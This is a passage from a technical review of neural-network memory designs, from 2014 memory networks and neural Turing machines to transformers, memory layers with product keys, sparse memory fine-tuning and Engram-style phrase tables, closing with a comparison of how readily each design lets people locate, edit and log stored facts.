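Here $Q$ stacks many queries so that the computer can process them together, $K$ holds the keys (the $m_i$ of the memory network) and $V$ holds the values (the $c_i$). The only new part is the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of $d_k$, so keys of 64 numbers often give scores as large as 8. Two slots with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Softmax then barely responds to small changes in the scores, so the gradients used in training become very small. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ turns the scores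 into 1 and 0 and the weights into 0.73 and 0.27.

In a transformer, layers take the place of hops. After each read, the transformer adds the result to the vector it started from and passes the sum on, as the memory network does when it updates its query with $u' = u + o$. The original transformer has six layers in the half that reads the source sentence and six in the half that writes the translation. Each attention layer runs eight reads in parallel, called heads, because a single weighted average would blur different kinds of information. Both designs add a vector for each item's position, since a weighted sum ignores order. Vaswani and colleagues also keep the older vocabulary, using "memory keys and values" for what the writing half reads from the source sentence.

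A memory network makes one query per answer, and its slots hold the same sentences at every hop. In a transformer, every token has its own query, and each layer replaces the vector in every token's slot. Because each token has its own slot, the network doesn't have to learn where to write. This avoids the problems with blurred writes, searches that find freed slots and allocation of space that had given neural Turing machines and their successors so much trouble. Correia and Colombini place the neural Turing machine's reads and the attention of translation systems in the same class.

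### Unstable training and labelled facts

Instability may help explain the decline of explicit memory, since a typical run of the differentiable neural computer did far worse than its best run, and several versions of the neural Turing machine crashed in training. But transformers needed careful handling too. Vaswani and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, over the first 4,000 of 100,000 steps. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reported that an ordinary transformer trained on bAbI overfitted (learned the training questions without generalising) at every network size they tried.

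Fixes for the differentiable neural computer were also available by 2019, but they didn't bring it into wide use. Instability probably discouraged some researchers, and the transformer removed the learned writing to memory that caused much of it. Instability is a weaker explanation for why transformers replaced the end-to-end memory network, which had no learned writing.

The original memory networks' dependence on labelled facts explains even less of the shift to transformers. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had removed the need for those labels two years before the transformer appeared, and the neural Turing machine had never used them.

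### Speed on parallel hardware

Vaswani and colleagues justified building a network from attention alone by comparing the computation per layer, the number of operations that must run in sequence, and the length of the path a signal travels between distant words.

| Layer | Computation | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within a text | grows with $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
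| Recurrent | grows with $n d^2$ | grows with $n$ | grows with $n$ |

Here $n$ is the number of words and $d$ the length of each vector. For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, $n^2d$ is about 1.3 million and $nd^2$ about 13 million, so attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. For a text of 1,000 words it needs about twice as many. Attention is still faster, because a recurrent network has to take 1,000 steps in order, whereas an attention layer can compare all the words at once on parallel hardware.

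Like a recurrent network, the neural Turing machine must process its steps in order, but the constraint is stronger. Each write changes the memory that the next read depends on, so even with a feedforward controller the machine can't start step 500 until it has finished step 499. Soft lookup made very large memories slow, but the amount of computation can't have been the deciding problem in itself. A three-hop memory network computes at most 150 read weights per answer, while a single transformer head computes a million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Researchers accepted that much computation because the comparisons can run in parallel.

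The translation results, measured in BLEU, show what the speed was worth.

| English-to-German system | BLEU | Training cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional system | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat the recurrent system and used about a seventh of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues trained it in 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey, also attributes the design's appeal to better parallelisation and faster training.

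That comparison includes no memory network or neural Turing machine, so it is direct evidence only about recurrent and convolutional translators. Dehghani and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, writing that neural Turing machines and similar networks perform well only on algorithmic tasks. The decline of end-to-end memory networks is harder to explain, since three hops in sequence are no obstacle to parallel hardware. Their handicap was that a network with one query per answer learns from one prediction at a time, whereas a transformer in training predicts every word of its output in a single pass.

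### A benchmark that stopped telling networks apart

*Universal Transformers* compares the old designs with the new one most directly. A universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. In one version, the number of repetitions varies from word to word, using a halting method that Alex Graves, lead author of *Neural Turing Machines*, published in 2016. The table covers networks trained on all 20 bAbI tasks together.

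| Network | Error, 10,000 training questions per task | Tasks failed | Error, 1,000 training questions per task | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 22.1% | 12 | 26.8% | 14 |
| Universal transformer | 0.47% | 0 | 8.50% | 8 |
| Universal transformer with halting | 0.29% | 0 | 7.78% | 5 |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 2.9% | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| End-to-end memory network | 7.5% | 6 | 12.4% | 11 |

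These results are again the best of several runs, ten for the transformers. On these questions, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the memory networks it displaced.

The universal transformer succeeded with methods similar to those of memory networks. Dehghani and colleagues gave it one vector per sentence, so each sentence acted as a memory slot. It reused its weights at every step, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues had done between hops in one version of their network. Its attention started out almost uniform and then sharpened around the supporting facts. The halting version took an average of 2.3 steps per sentence on questions that need one supporting fact, 3.1 on those that need two and 3.8 on those that need three.

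The ordinary transformer also did badly at copying, a task that suited the neural Turing machine. Dehghani and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of 40 digits and tested them on strings of 400. The transformer got 53% of the digits right and copied 3% of the strings perfectly. An LSTM got 45% of the digits and 9% of the strings right, and the universal transformer got 91% and 35%. They didn't test a neural Turing machine, but the 2014 version had copied sequences six times as long as those it was trained on with only a few mistakes.

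Transformers therefore didn't replace memory networks by doing better on the tasks that explicit memory was built for. Those tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. Recurrent entity networks, an explicit-memory design, had already passed all 20 bAbI tasks in 2016 with an average error of 0.5%. *PonderNet* (2021) reported an error of 0.15% for a transformer with an improved halting method, against 0.29% for the universal transformer, a difference of about one question in 700.

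The best universal transformer still failed five tasks on the version of bAbI with 1,000 training questions per task, so that version remained useful for comparing networks. Saturation explains why success on bAbI no longer impressed anyone, but not why the field chose the ordinary transformer, which failed 12 of the tasks. The ordinary transformer performed better on translation, where the explicit memories had achieved little.

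### Facts in the weights

Pretraining is training a network on a very large body of general text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words, before it is used for a particular task. A memory network that answers questions about films needs someone to fill its memory with facts about them, whereas a large pretrained language model can answer many such questions from its weights alone.

Researchers in 2015 didn't expect keeping memory in the weights to be a strength. In a talk on end-to-end memory networks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues said that an image-recognition network's only "memory" is in its weights, and presented the lack of explicit memory as a gap their work would fill. On the film questions of 2016, a network with no separate store of facts got more than half the answers right, which was an early hint of how much weights could hold.

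Pretraining can't explain the transformer's first success, because the translation systems of 2017 learned from 4.5 million sentence pairs with no general pretraining. It better explains why few people later felt the need to add a store of facts. But it didn't remove that need entirely, since Verga and colleagues still saw reason to attach a fact memory to a pretrained model in 2020. Researchers can also pretrain any network that predicts text, not just transformers. Pretraining favors designs that can process the most text for the same money, so the explanation comes back to speed.

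Speed on parallel hardware is therefore the best-supported explanation, and pretraining is the most likely reason the advantage grew. A firmer conclusion would require training neural Turing machines, memory networks and transformers on the same large body of text with the same budget, which the comparisons above don't do.

Nobody designs the store that training creates in the weights, but its mathematics is simple for a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Each training example changes $W$ by the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer received. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, use this to rewrite the layer's output as

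$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where $W_0$ holds the weights before training. This is a key-value memory with one slot per training example. The key is the old input, the value is the error signal, and the dot product replaces softmax. As Irie and colleagues note, nothing in such a memory is ever forgotten, and the only limit on what it can recall is how well the search works.

They tested this view on a small network trained first on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothes. The second round of training cut its accuracy on digits from 97% to 45%. In one example, the network classified a clear "1" as a "3". The image strongly matched stored digits of the right class, but it also matched pictures of dresses, which are labeled 3 in the second dataset. If the search had skipped the slots from the clothing pictures, the network would have classified digits as accurately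 as before.

The slots in a real layer can't be read individually, because the layer has added them all together into one matrix of fixed size. To see them, Irie and colleagues had to record every input during training, which produced 384,000 slots per layer for the digits alone. Their method doesn't work on a network that is already trained. The 2014 memory network keeps "Joe left the milk" in slot 5, whereas a real layer spreads whatever it learned from that sentence over the whole matrix.

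### Interpretability as a "side benefit"

Vaswani and colleagues give three reasons for relying on attention, then add that "as side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models". They looked at the attention weights of their trained models and found that different heads did different jobs, many of which seemed related to sentence structure. *Universal Transformers* also plots attention weights, but it justifies its design by accuracy, generalisation and the range of computations the network can perform.

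These papers give no evidence that interpretability influenced the choice between transformers and explicit memory. A few researchers did value it, as Šuster and colleagues did when they picked a memory network for medical questions. But the benchmarks didn't measure how traceable the older designs were or how illegible their vectors were, so neither the strength nor the weakness affected the comparison.

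### Text in the context window

Part of the work that explicit memory did now happens in the context window, the text a language model reads before it produces its next token. Much like the memory of the 2014 network, the window holds plain text that anyone can read, and a user can change a sentence without retraining. The model then recomputes the affected vectors from the new text, so stale vectors don't build up as the model's weights change, and no trace of the old sentence remains in neighbouring slots. But the model may still answer from what its weights hold rather than from the correction, as happened for most questions when Verga and colleagues changed facts in their model's separate memory.

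In a transformer, it is harder to see which sentences an answer used than in a memory network. The original transformer's encoder has six layers of eight attention heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 48 million attention weights. Only the input is readable text, because after the first layer each token's slot holds a vector that mixes in information from other tokens.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

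A transformer's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and contain about two-thirds of the parameters of a typical transformer language model. An appendix to an early version of *Attention Is All You Need*, cited by Irie and colleagues, showed that such a layer can be seen as attention over trained parameters instead of text.

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, who was lead author on *End-To-End Memory Networks*, took this further with other colleagues in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). They removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention layer extra learned keys and values that stay the same for every text. A single softmax covers both the words in the context and these "persistent vectors". The number of parameters is the same if there are as many persistent vectors as the feed-forward layer had hidden units.

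Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what ordinary feed-forward layers store. Leaving out a constant term, they set the layer beside a memory network's read:

$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top)\,V, \qquad MN(x) = \text{softmax}(x \cdot K^\top)\,V$$

The rows of $K$ are keys, the rows of $V$ are values, and $f$ is usually a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the film memory with scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives the second slot about a twentieth of the first slot's weight, while ReLU gives it a quarter. If the scores are −6, −9 and −10, softmax returns the same blend as before, but ReLU gives every slot zero weight. A feed-forward layer can therefore return nothing when no key matches, which a basic memory network can't do.

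Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 slots in each layer. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 slots and found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that most strongly activated each one. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. The students found at least one pattern for every slot and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the openings often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

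To read the values, Geva and colleagues passed them through the model's output matrix, much as Henaff and colleagues had done with the slots of recurrent entity networks. They then found the opening that most strongly activated each key and checked whether the word that followed it was the value's top word. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the later ones, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Slots in the upper layers evidently help to predict the next word, but the top word for most of their values isn't the one a person would expect from the key.

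The evidence for what a slot means in general is weaker, because the students saw only the 25 strongest cases for each slot. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the slots in a layer, and the training text has over 100 million tokens, so an average slot responds to at least ten million of them. One slot in the fifth layer responded to the word "press" both in sentences about players pressing buttons and in sentences about press conferences.

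Later papers mostly build on this reading without settling it. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) applies it to speech models. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes how to construct a single matrix that stores, for every word, how likely each other word is to follow it. The lookup works as long as the vectors for different words are nearly at right angles. This proves that a layer can act as a key-value memory if someone chooses its weights for that purpose, but trained layers may not work that way. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a more favourable claim. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, so the claim is that the slots are almost as easy to interpret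 without them.

Geva and colleagues' own results show why legible slots wouldn't be enough. In at least 68% of the cases they tested, a layer's top word was not the top word of any of its slots. When a slot's top word did match its layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of". A single input activates between 6,500 and 33,000 slots across all 16 layers. Someone who wanted to correct one fact would have to find out which of those slots stored it and what else they did.

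## Memory layers in today's language models

In the language model that Geva and colleagues examined, each feed-forward layer typically used hundreds or thousands of its slots at once. Researchers replace one or a few of a transformer's feed-forward layers with memory layers, which have far more slots, often a million or more, but use only a few dozen for each token. Someone trying to find or correct a fact in a memory layer therefore has far fewer slots to consider for each token.

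A memory layer is read much like an end-to-end memory network, but its keys and values are trained parameters and every token makes its own query. The layer applies softmax only to the scores of the best-matching keys, typically 32, and adds the weighted sum of their values to the token's vector.

Most designs run several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel. With four heads and about a million slots, a token reads at most 128 slots, or 0.012% of the memory.

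As in the early memory networks, the weights add up to one even if all 32 matches are poor. Berges and colleagues tried adding one fixed key and value to every selection, which works rather like a "no answer" slot. They left it out because the gains were small and inconsistent and it slowed training. Their final design can still shrink the output towards zero, because it multiplies the output by numbers calculated from the token's vector.

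### A million keys from two short lists

Comparing every token with a million keys would be far too slow. Rae and colleagues' approximate index avoided these comparisons, but it needed regular rebuilding as training moved the keys. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) introduced an exact search that needs no index, by building each key from two halves.

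Two lists of 1,000 half-keys define a million full keys, each with its own value, because any half-key from the first list can be joined to any from the second. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes this as a square grid of addresses. In a grid 1,000 slots wide, half-keys 412 and 87 lead to slot 412,087. The layer stores only the 2,000 half-keys, not the million full keys.

To search, the layer splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list. A full key's score is the sum of its two half-scores, because a dot product is a sum. Suppose the layer reads the two highest-scoring slots, and the highest half-scores are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.4 in the first list and 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1 in the second. It keeps the top two from each list and adds them in all four combinations to get 5.0, 4.8, 4.5 and 4.3. It then reads the slots scoring 5.0 and 4.8, with weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

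No other slot can score higher than these two, because a key that uses the third-best half-key from the first list always scores lower than the two keys that join the same second half to the best or second-best half-key. The search takes 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors, the same work as 1,000 full comparisons. To find the best 32 slots, the layer also has to add 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of scores.

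Sharing half-keys makes it harder to edit just one slot. Half-key 412 is part of the address of every slot from 412,000 to 412,999, so altering it would affect all thousand. Each value belongs to a single slot, so a person can safely edit only the values.

Lample and colleagues trained transformers on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer had a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 16.0 for a 24-layer model without one, and ran almost twice as fast.

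Product keys also lead a model to use more of its slots. In a smaller test with about 147,000 slots, the model with product keys used 99.6% of them on the test articles, while the model with ordinary separate keys used 10.1%. With a million slots, Lample and colleagues raised usage from 25.8% to 80.3% by normalising the queries. Even then, about 200,000 slots went unused on the test articles, and the usage figures don't show whether those slots held rare facts or nothing useful.

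### Comparisons with dense and mixture-of-experts models

Berges and colleagues at Meta posted "Memory Layers at Scale" in December 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They attribute the long gap after the first memory networks partly to hardware. The speed of an ordinary dense layer depends on how fast a processor can do arithmetic, which chip makers have spent decades improving. A memory layer does little arithmetic, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the processor can fetch values from memory. Berges and colleagues had to write their own fetching code, which ran six times as fast as the standard version.

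Their improved design, Memory+, has three memory layers that share one pool of slots. They compared it with dense models and with two other designs that add parameters without adding much computation, mixture-of-experts models and PEER. A mixture-of-experts model splits a feed-forward layer into several networks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. PEER is closer to a memory layer, but its slots hold small pieces of a feed-forward layer instead of plain vectors.

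The table shows scores out of 100 on two sets of factual questions and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Every model except the one in the last row started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter design, trained on a trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
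| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| One memory layer | 3.4 billion | 9.8 | 39.5 | 72.3 |
| Memory+ | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory+ with 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2, dense | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

The gains are largest on factual questions, as expected of a memory. The comparison with mixtures of experts is less convincing because, to match the number of parameters, Berges and colleagues gave the mixture only four experts and used one per token at test time. Recent models have dozens and use several per token. PEER is a stronger baseline, and it came within half a point of Memory+ on TriviaQA.

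The version with 64 million slots nearly matched Llama 2 on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 had trained on twice as many tokens with ten times the computation. But the memory version needed about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2. Memory layers save computation by using more storage, which is worthwhile only if storage is cheap and fast enough.

The advantage was smaller in larger models. Berges and colleagues added 16 million memory slots to a model with eight billion parameters and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After 200 billion training tokens, it scored 50.1 and the dense model scored 41.4. After a trillion tokens, the scores were 63.0 and 59.7. On MBPP, a programming test, the memory model scored slightly lower than the dense model at both points. They didn't train a mixture-of-experts model of this size.

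### Training only the slots that a new fact uses

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new material, which often damages what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LoRA, a popular remedy, freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices added to them, but those matrices still affect every token. Berges and colleagues hoped that memory layers would allow updates that changed only a few slots.

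A team that included Berges tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Training every slot that a new fact activates turned out to be a poor method, because some of those slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The team therefore ranked slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of one document but rare in others:

$$\text{score} = p \,\log\frac{N+1}{d+1}$$

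Here $p$ is the slot's share of all lookups in the current batch of training text, $N$ is the number of batches of general text used for comparison (1,000 in the main experiments), and $d$ is the number of those batches that used the slot.

Suppose a batch makes 100,000 lookups. Slot A receives 200 of them and appears in 900 of the 1,000 comparison batches, while slot B receives 50 and appears in four. Slot A scores about 0.0002 and slot B about 0.0026, so B ranks far higher. Training then changes only the values of the highest-ranked slots. The other slots still contribute to the model's output, but their contents stay fixed.

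In the main experiment, the team taught 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each fact, they filled a batch with paraphrases of it and let training change 500 of the million or so slots. Sparse fine-tuning, full fine-tuning and LoRA all learned the new facts about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.7 for sparse fine-tuning. But the score on Natural Questions, a dataset that none of the new facts came from, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse fine-tuning.

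Those percentages are relative to a low starting point. The ordinary model seems to have had an F1 of only about 0.14 on Natural Questions, judging by runs in which the training rate was too low to change anything. The team also used a different optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes) for the sparse method. That explains only part of the gap, because sparse fine-tuning still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser.

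The ranking also mattered: choosing slots by raw use, without the comparison text, led to more forgetting, and the difference grew when training changed only 50 slots. Fine-tuning all the weights of the memory model did much worse still. A slotted memory therefore didn't prevent forgetting unless training also left most of the model unchanged.

To find out how widely a fact is spread, the team looked for slots that the model used for every paraphrase of the fact and again when answering the question. Each fact typically had 100 to 500 such slots. Changing 25 of them was enough to teach the model the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, while a fact about the first American-born winner of golf's British Open took 100.

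A second experiment used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia. With full fine-tuning or LoRA, the model learned the passages as well as it did with sparse fine-tuning, but it again forgot more. Both experiments taught the model true facts, so they don't show how well sparse fine-tuning replaces false information the model has already learned.

### Adding memory to an existing model

The Meta team's model had its memory from the start of training. A University of Michigan group tried to add memory to a model that was already trained. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, they replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general instructions until it recovered, and then taught it new facts.

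They also tried another ranking rule, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{score} = p\,\log\frac{p\,S}{d+1}$$

$S$ is the sum of $d+1$ over all slots. The new formula is TF-IDF with $N+1$ replaced by $p\,S$, so it gives extra weight to slots that the current batch uses heavily.

Training on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was steadier with the new rule. When the model learned from TriviaQA, it kept slightly more of its performance on Natural Questions with the old rule. With either rule, the model learned the new material within a few hundred steps. Full fine-tuning taught it less and worsened its school maths.

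This is weaker evidence than the Meta results. The Michigan group reported its results only as curves and compared its method only with full fine-tuning. That baseline may have been too easy to beat, since full fine-tuning learned new facts perfectly well in Meta's experiments. The descriptions of the set-up also conflict, with 20,000 examples for the recovery stage in one place and 10,000 in another.

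The same group's next paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), added a comparison with LoRA and trained the same Qwen model on a harder task, multiple-choice medical exam questions. Sparse fine-tuning raised the model's score by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of its old abilities within about a point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but clearly changed both measures.

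Meta's sparse method therefore learned as much as its rivals, and the Michigan version learned less. One possible reason is that Meta's model had trained with its memory on a huge amount of text, while the Michigan model got its memory late. Another is that an exam tests more than individual facts, and an ability spread across the whole model may be hard to improve by changing a few slots. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

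*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) combines trained slots with the older idea of writing to memory at run time. While the model reads a text, gradient descent continues to update the slots the layer uses, so the layer can store new associations without a separate training session. After training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, the model could find a fact planted in a text of 128,000 tokens.

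### Looking up phrases

In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram uses the text itself, rather than trained keys, to select slots. The general name for this approach is conditional memory.

Suppose each word is one token and the model has just read "directed by Ridley Scott". At "Scott", Engram takes the last two tokens, "Ridley Scott", and the last three, "by Ridley Scott". For each phrase, it uses eight hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn a phrase into a row number in a table of trained vectors. It then joins the contents of the 16 rows into one vector.

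About 99,000 distinct tokens make nearly a quadrillion three-token phrases, too many for each to have its own row in the table, so unrelated phrases share rows. Two phrases that share one row will probably differ in the other seven, so the model can still tell them apart. The joined vector for a phrase is the same in every context, whether a text is about Ridley Scott or only mentions him. The layer therefore compares the vector with the token's current state and computes a gate between 0 and 1, which scales the vector down when it doesn't fit.

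Anyone can work out which rows a text will use before running the model. But the gates depend on the model's state, so the list of rows doesn't show how much each one contributes.

Cheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model and an Engram model, each with 26.7 billion parameters. The Engram model had 55 experts per layer instead of 72 and used the freed parameters for its table. Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

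| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The model gained less on plain factual questions than on reasoning, the reverse of what Berges and colleagues had found. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, with the table, the early layers no longer need to recognise common phrases. In one published example, an ordinary language model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. The fifth layer of the Engram model corresponded to roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model on a measure of similarity between layers.

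They also switched the table off after training, a test that Kaushik and Lipton's experiments on memory networks lacked. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, calculated from the results that switching it off removed 56% to 71% of the score on factual recall, 33% to 64% on mathematical and other step-by-step problems, and only 7% to 19% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The table evidently supplies more than facts, although a model that has always had a table may also do badly without it simply because the change is unfamiliar.

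### Editing a fact in a phrase table

An editor who wants to change a fact in such a table has two problems. A reworded question may use rows that nobody has edited, and a common phrase may appear in many unrelated questions. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, dealt with both by changing several rows together:

1. They had the model write several versions of the same question.
2. They searched for a single change to the memory's output that made the model give the new answer to all of them.
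3. They found the rows each version used and calculated changes to them that would together produce that output, with a penalty for changing rows that many other texts are likely to use.

Suppose a question uses a common row with a penalty of 1 and a rare row with a penalty of 0.1, and the output has to rise by 1. The calculation minimises the squared error plus, for each row, the penalty times the square of the row's change. The best solution raises the rare row by 0.83 and the common row by only 0.08, which moves the output 92% of the way to its target.

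On a standard collection of altered facts, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of reworded ones. Training the rows for the subject's name did almost as well on the original wording (99.0%) but reached only 59.1% on rewordings. The edited model's score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%, and from 41.6% to 38.3% on a second collection. On questions that combined a changed fact with other facts, Cai and colleagues got nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method when the model reasoned step by step.

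These results are much better than the 30% Verga and colleagues got with their fact memory, though the two groups used different questions. In the main formulas each phrase has its own vector, but in a hashed table several phrases can share a row, so editing the row for one phrase also affects the others.

### Which deployed models use them

Conditional memory reached products within a year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model DeepSeek released in September, lists Engram among the extensions to the model's architecture. According to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* from 华尔街见闻, the model has 552 billion parameters, and DeepSeek planned to start sending it all requests for the larger V4 Pro on 14 September. The same report describes V4.1 Flash as better than V4 Pro in everything except how much it knows, so a phrase table like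 Engram's doesn't guarantee that a smaller model will know as much as a larger one.

Cai and colleagues name Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with this kind of memory. In December 2026, Kellogg described such a memory in Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its table adds 20.5 billion parameters to the 35 billion in the model's name. Each row holds 128 numbers, so the table has about 160 million rows, and each token reads 16 of them.

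Memory layers with trained keys still appear to be a research design. Berges and colleagues warned that making theirs fast enough for large-scale use would take substantial engineering. Phrase tables avoid much of this difficulty. A memory layer can't choose its slots until the layers before it have produced the query, but a phrase table needs only the text. While the first layer is still running, a computer can start fetching the table's rows from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics processor's memory. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes putting the tables in a shared pool of memory to cut hardware costs further.

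The published arguments for phrase tables are about capacity and cost, and companies may not be using the tables to update what a model knows. Kellogg reports a study of a related model in which changing only the table preserved more of the model's mathematics and programming ability than LoRA did, but taught it less of the new material. Gupta and colleagues had found much the same with trained keys.

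## How old and new memories compare as tools for oversight

A memory layer has numbered slots, like the memory network of 2014. In the 2014 network, a simple program put one readable sentence in each slot. In a memory layer, training fills the slots with vectors and spreads a single fact over hundreds of slots. The table compares the designs on five properties that affect how much a person can check.

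| Property | Memory network (2014) | Key-value network (2016) | Neural Turing machine and successor (2014–2016) | Memory layer (2019 onwards) | Phrase table (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides where a fact goes | A rule: the next empty slot | The designer: one slot per fact | Training | Training | A rule: a hash of the phrase |
| What a slot holds | A sentence | A labelled pair or a window of text | A vector | A vector | A vector |
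| Facts per slot | One sentence's worth | Usually one | Usually one item, plus spill from other writes | Probably many | Everything learned about the phrases that share it |
| Slots read | One or two per answer | A weighted blend at each hop | A weighted blend of all slots at each step | Typically 32 per head for each token | Typically 16 for each token |
| Record of a write | The sentence itself | The pair itself | Order of writes at most | None, unless the trainers keep one | None, unless the trainers keep one |

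### Five properties of a slot

When a fixed rule assigns facts to slots, a person can find a fact without running the network. The 2014 memory network put the fifth sentence of the milk story in slot 5, and Miller and colleagues gave each film fact its own slot. Memory layers are closer to the neural Turing machine, which learned where to write. Lample and colleagues point out that each training input updates only a few slots, but the learned keys determine which ones.

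Phrase tables again use a rule to choose rows, so anyone can calculate which rows a phrase uses. But the rule depends on the phrase's wording rather than its meaning, so "Ridley Scott" and "the director of *Blade Runner*" lead to different rows. This means a person can't use the rule to look up where a fact is stored.

The second property, what a slot holds, probably matters most. People can read a sentence or a labelled pair, but they need a decoder for a vector. The DeepMind team could train a decoder for the Underground map because they knew which links the network had just read. Nobody has a similar record of what a memory layer stores, since its contents come from as many as a trillion tokens of text.

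Deleting a fact from a memory layer is risky because other facts share its slots. A fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots. If a model with a million slots knew a million facts and used 200 slots for each, the average slot would serve 200 facts. With 50,000 facts, it would still serve ten. In the design by Berges and colleagues, three layers also read from the same pool of slots, so changing one slot changes what the model retrieves at three depths.

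The more slots a model reads, the longer a person needs to follow its answer. With four heads, a memory layer reads 128 slots per token, so a 12-token question takes 1,536 reads in one layer and 4,608 in three. An ordinary feed-forward layer uses far more, but 4,608 vectors are still harder to go through than the two sentences behind the 2014 network's answer about the milk.

The last property is whether a memory keeps a record of what was written to it. A stored sentence shows what went into the memory, but not when or by whom. Once training ends, nothing in a memory layer shows which text changed which slot. A full log of pretraining on a trillion tokens would take about 500 terabytes for one layer, because the layer makes 128 trillion reads, each of which can change a slot, and each slot number takes four bytes to store. A later update is much easier to log, since it may change only 500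 slots.

### Tracing an answer through the slots

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* describes code that counts how often a model reads each memory slot while processing a batch of text, in order to choose which slots to change in training. An overseer could use the same counts as an exact log of reads from one memory layer.

The log does not cover the rest of the model. In the main experiments of *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the memory replaced the feed-forward layer in one of 22 blocks. The other 21 blocks kept their feed-forward layers, which have about 50 million weights each and can also hold facts.

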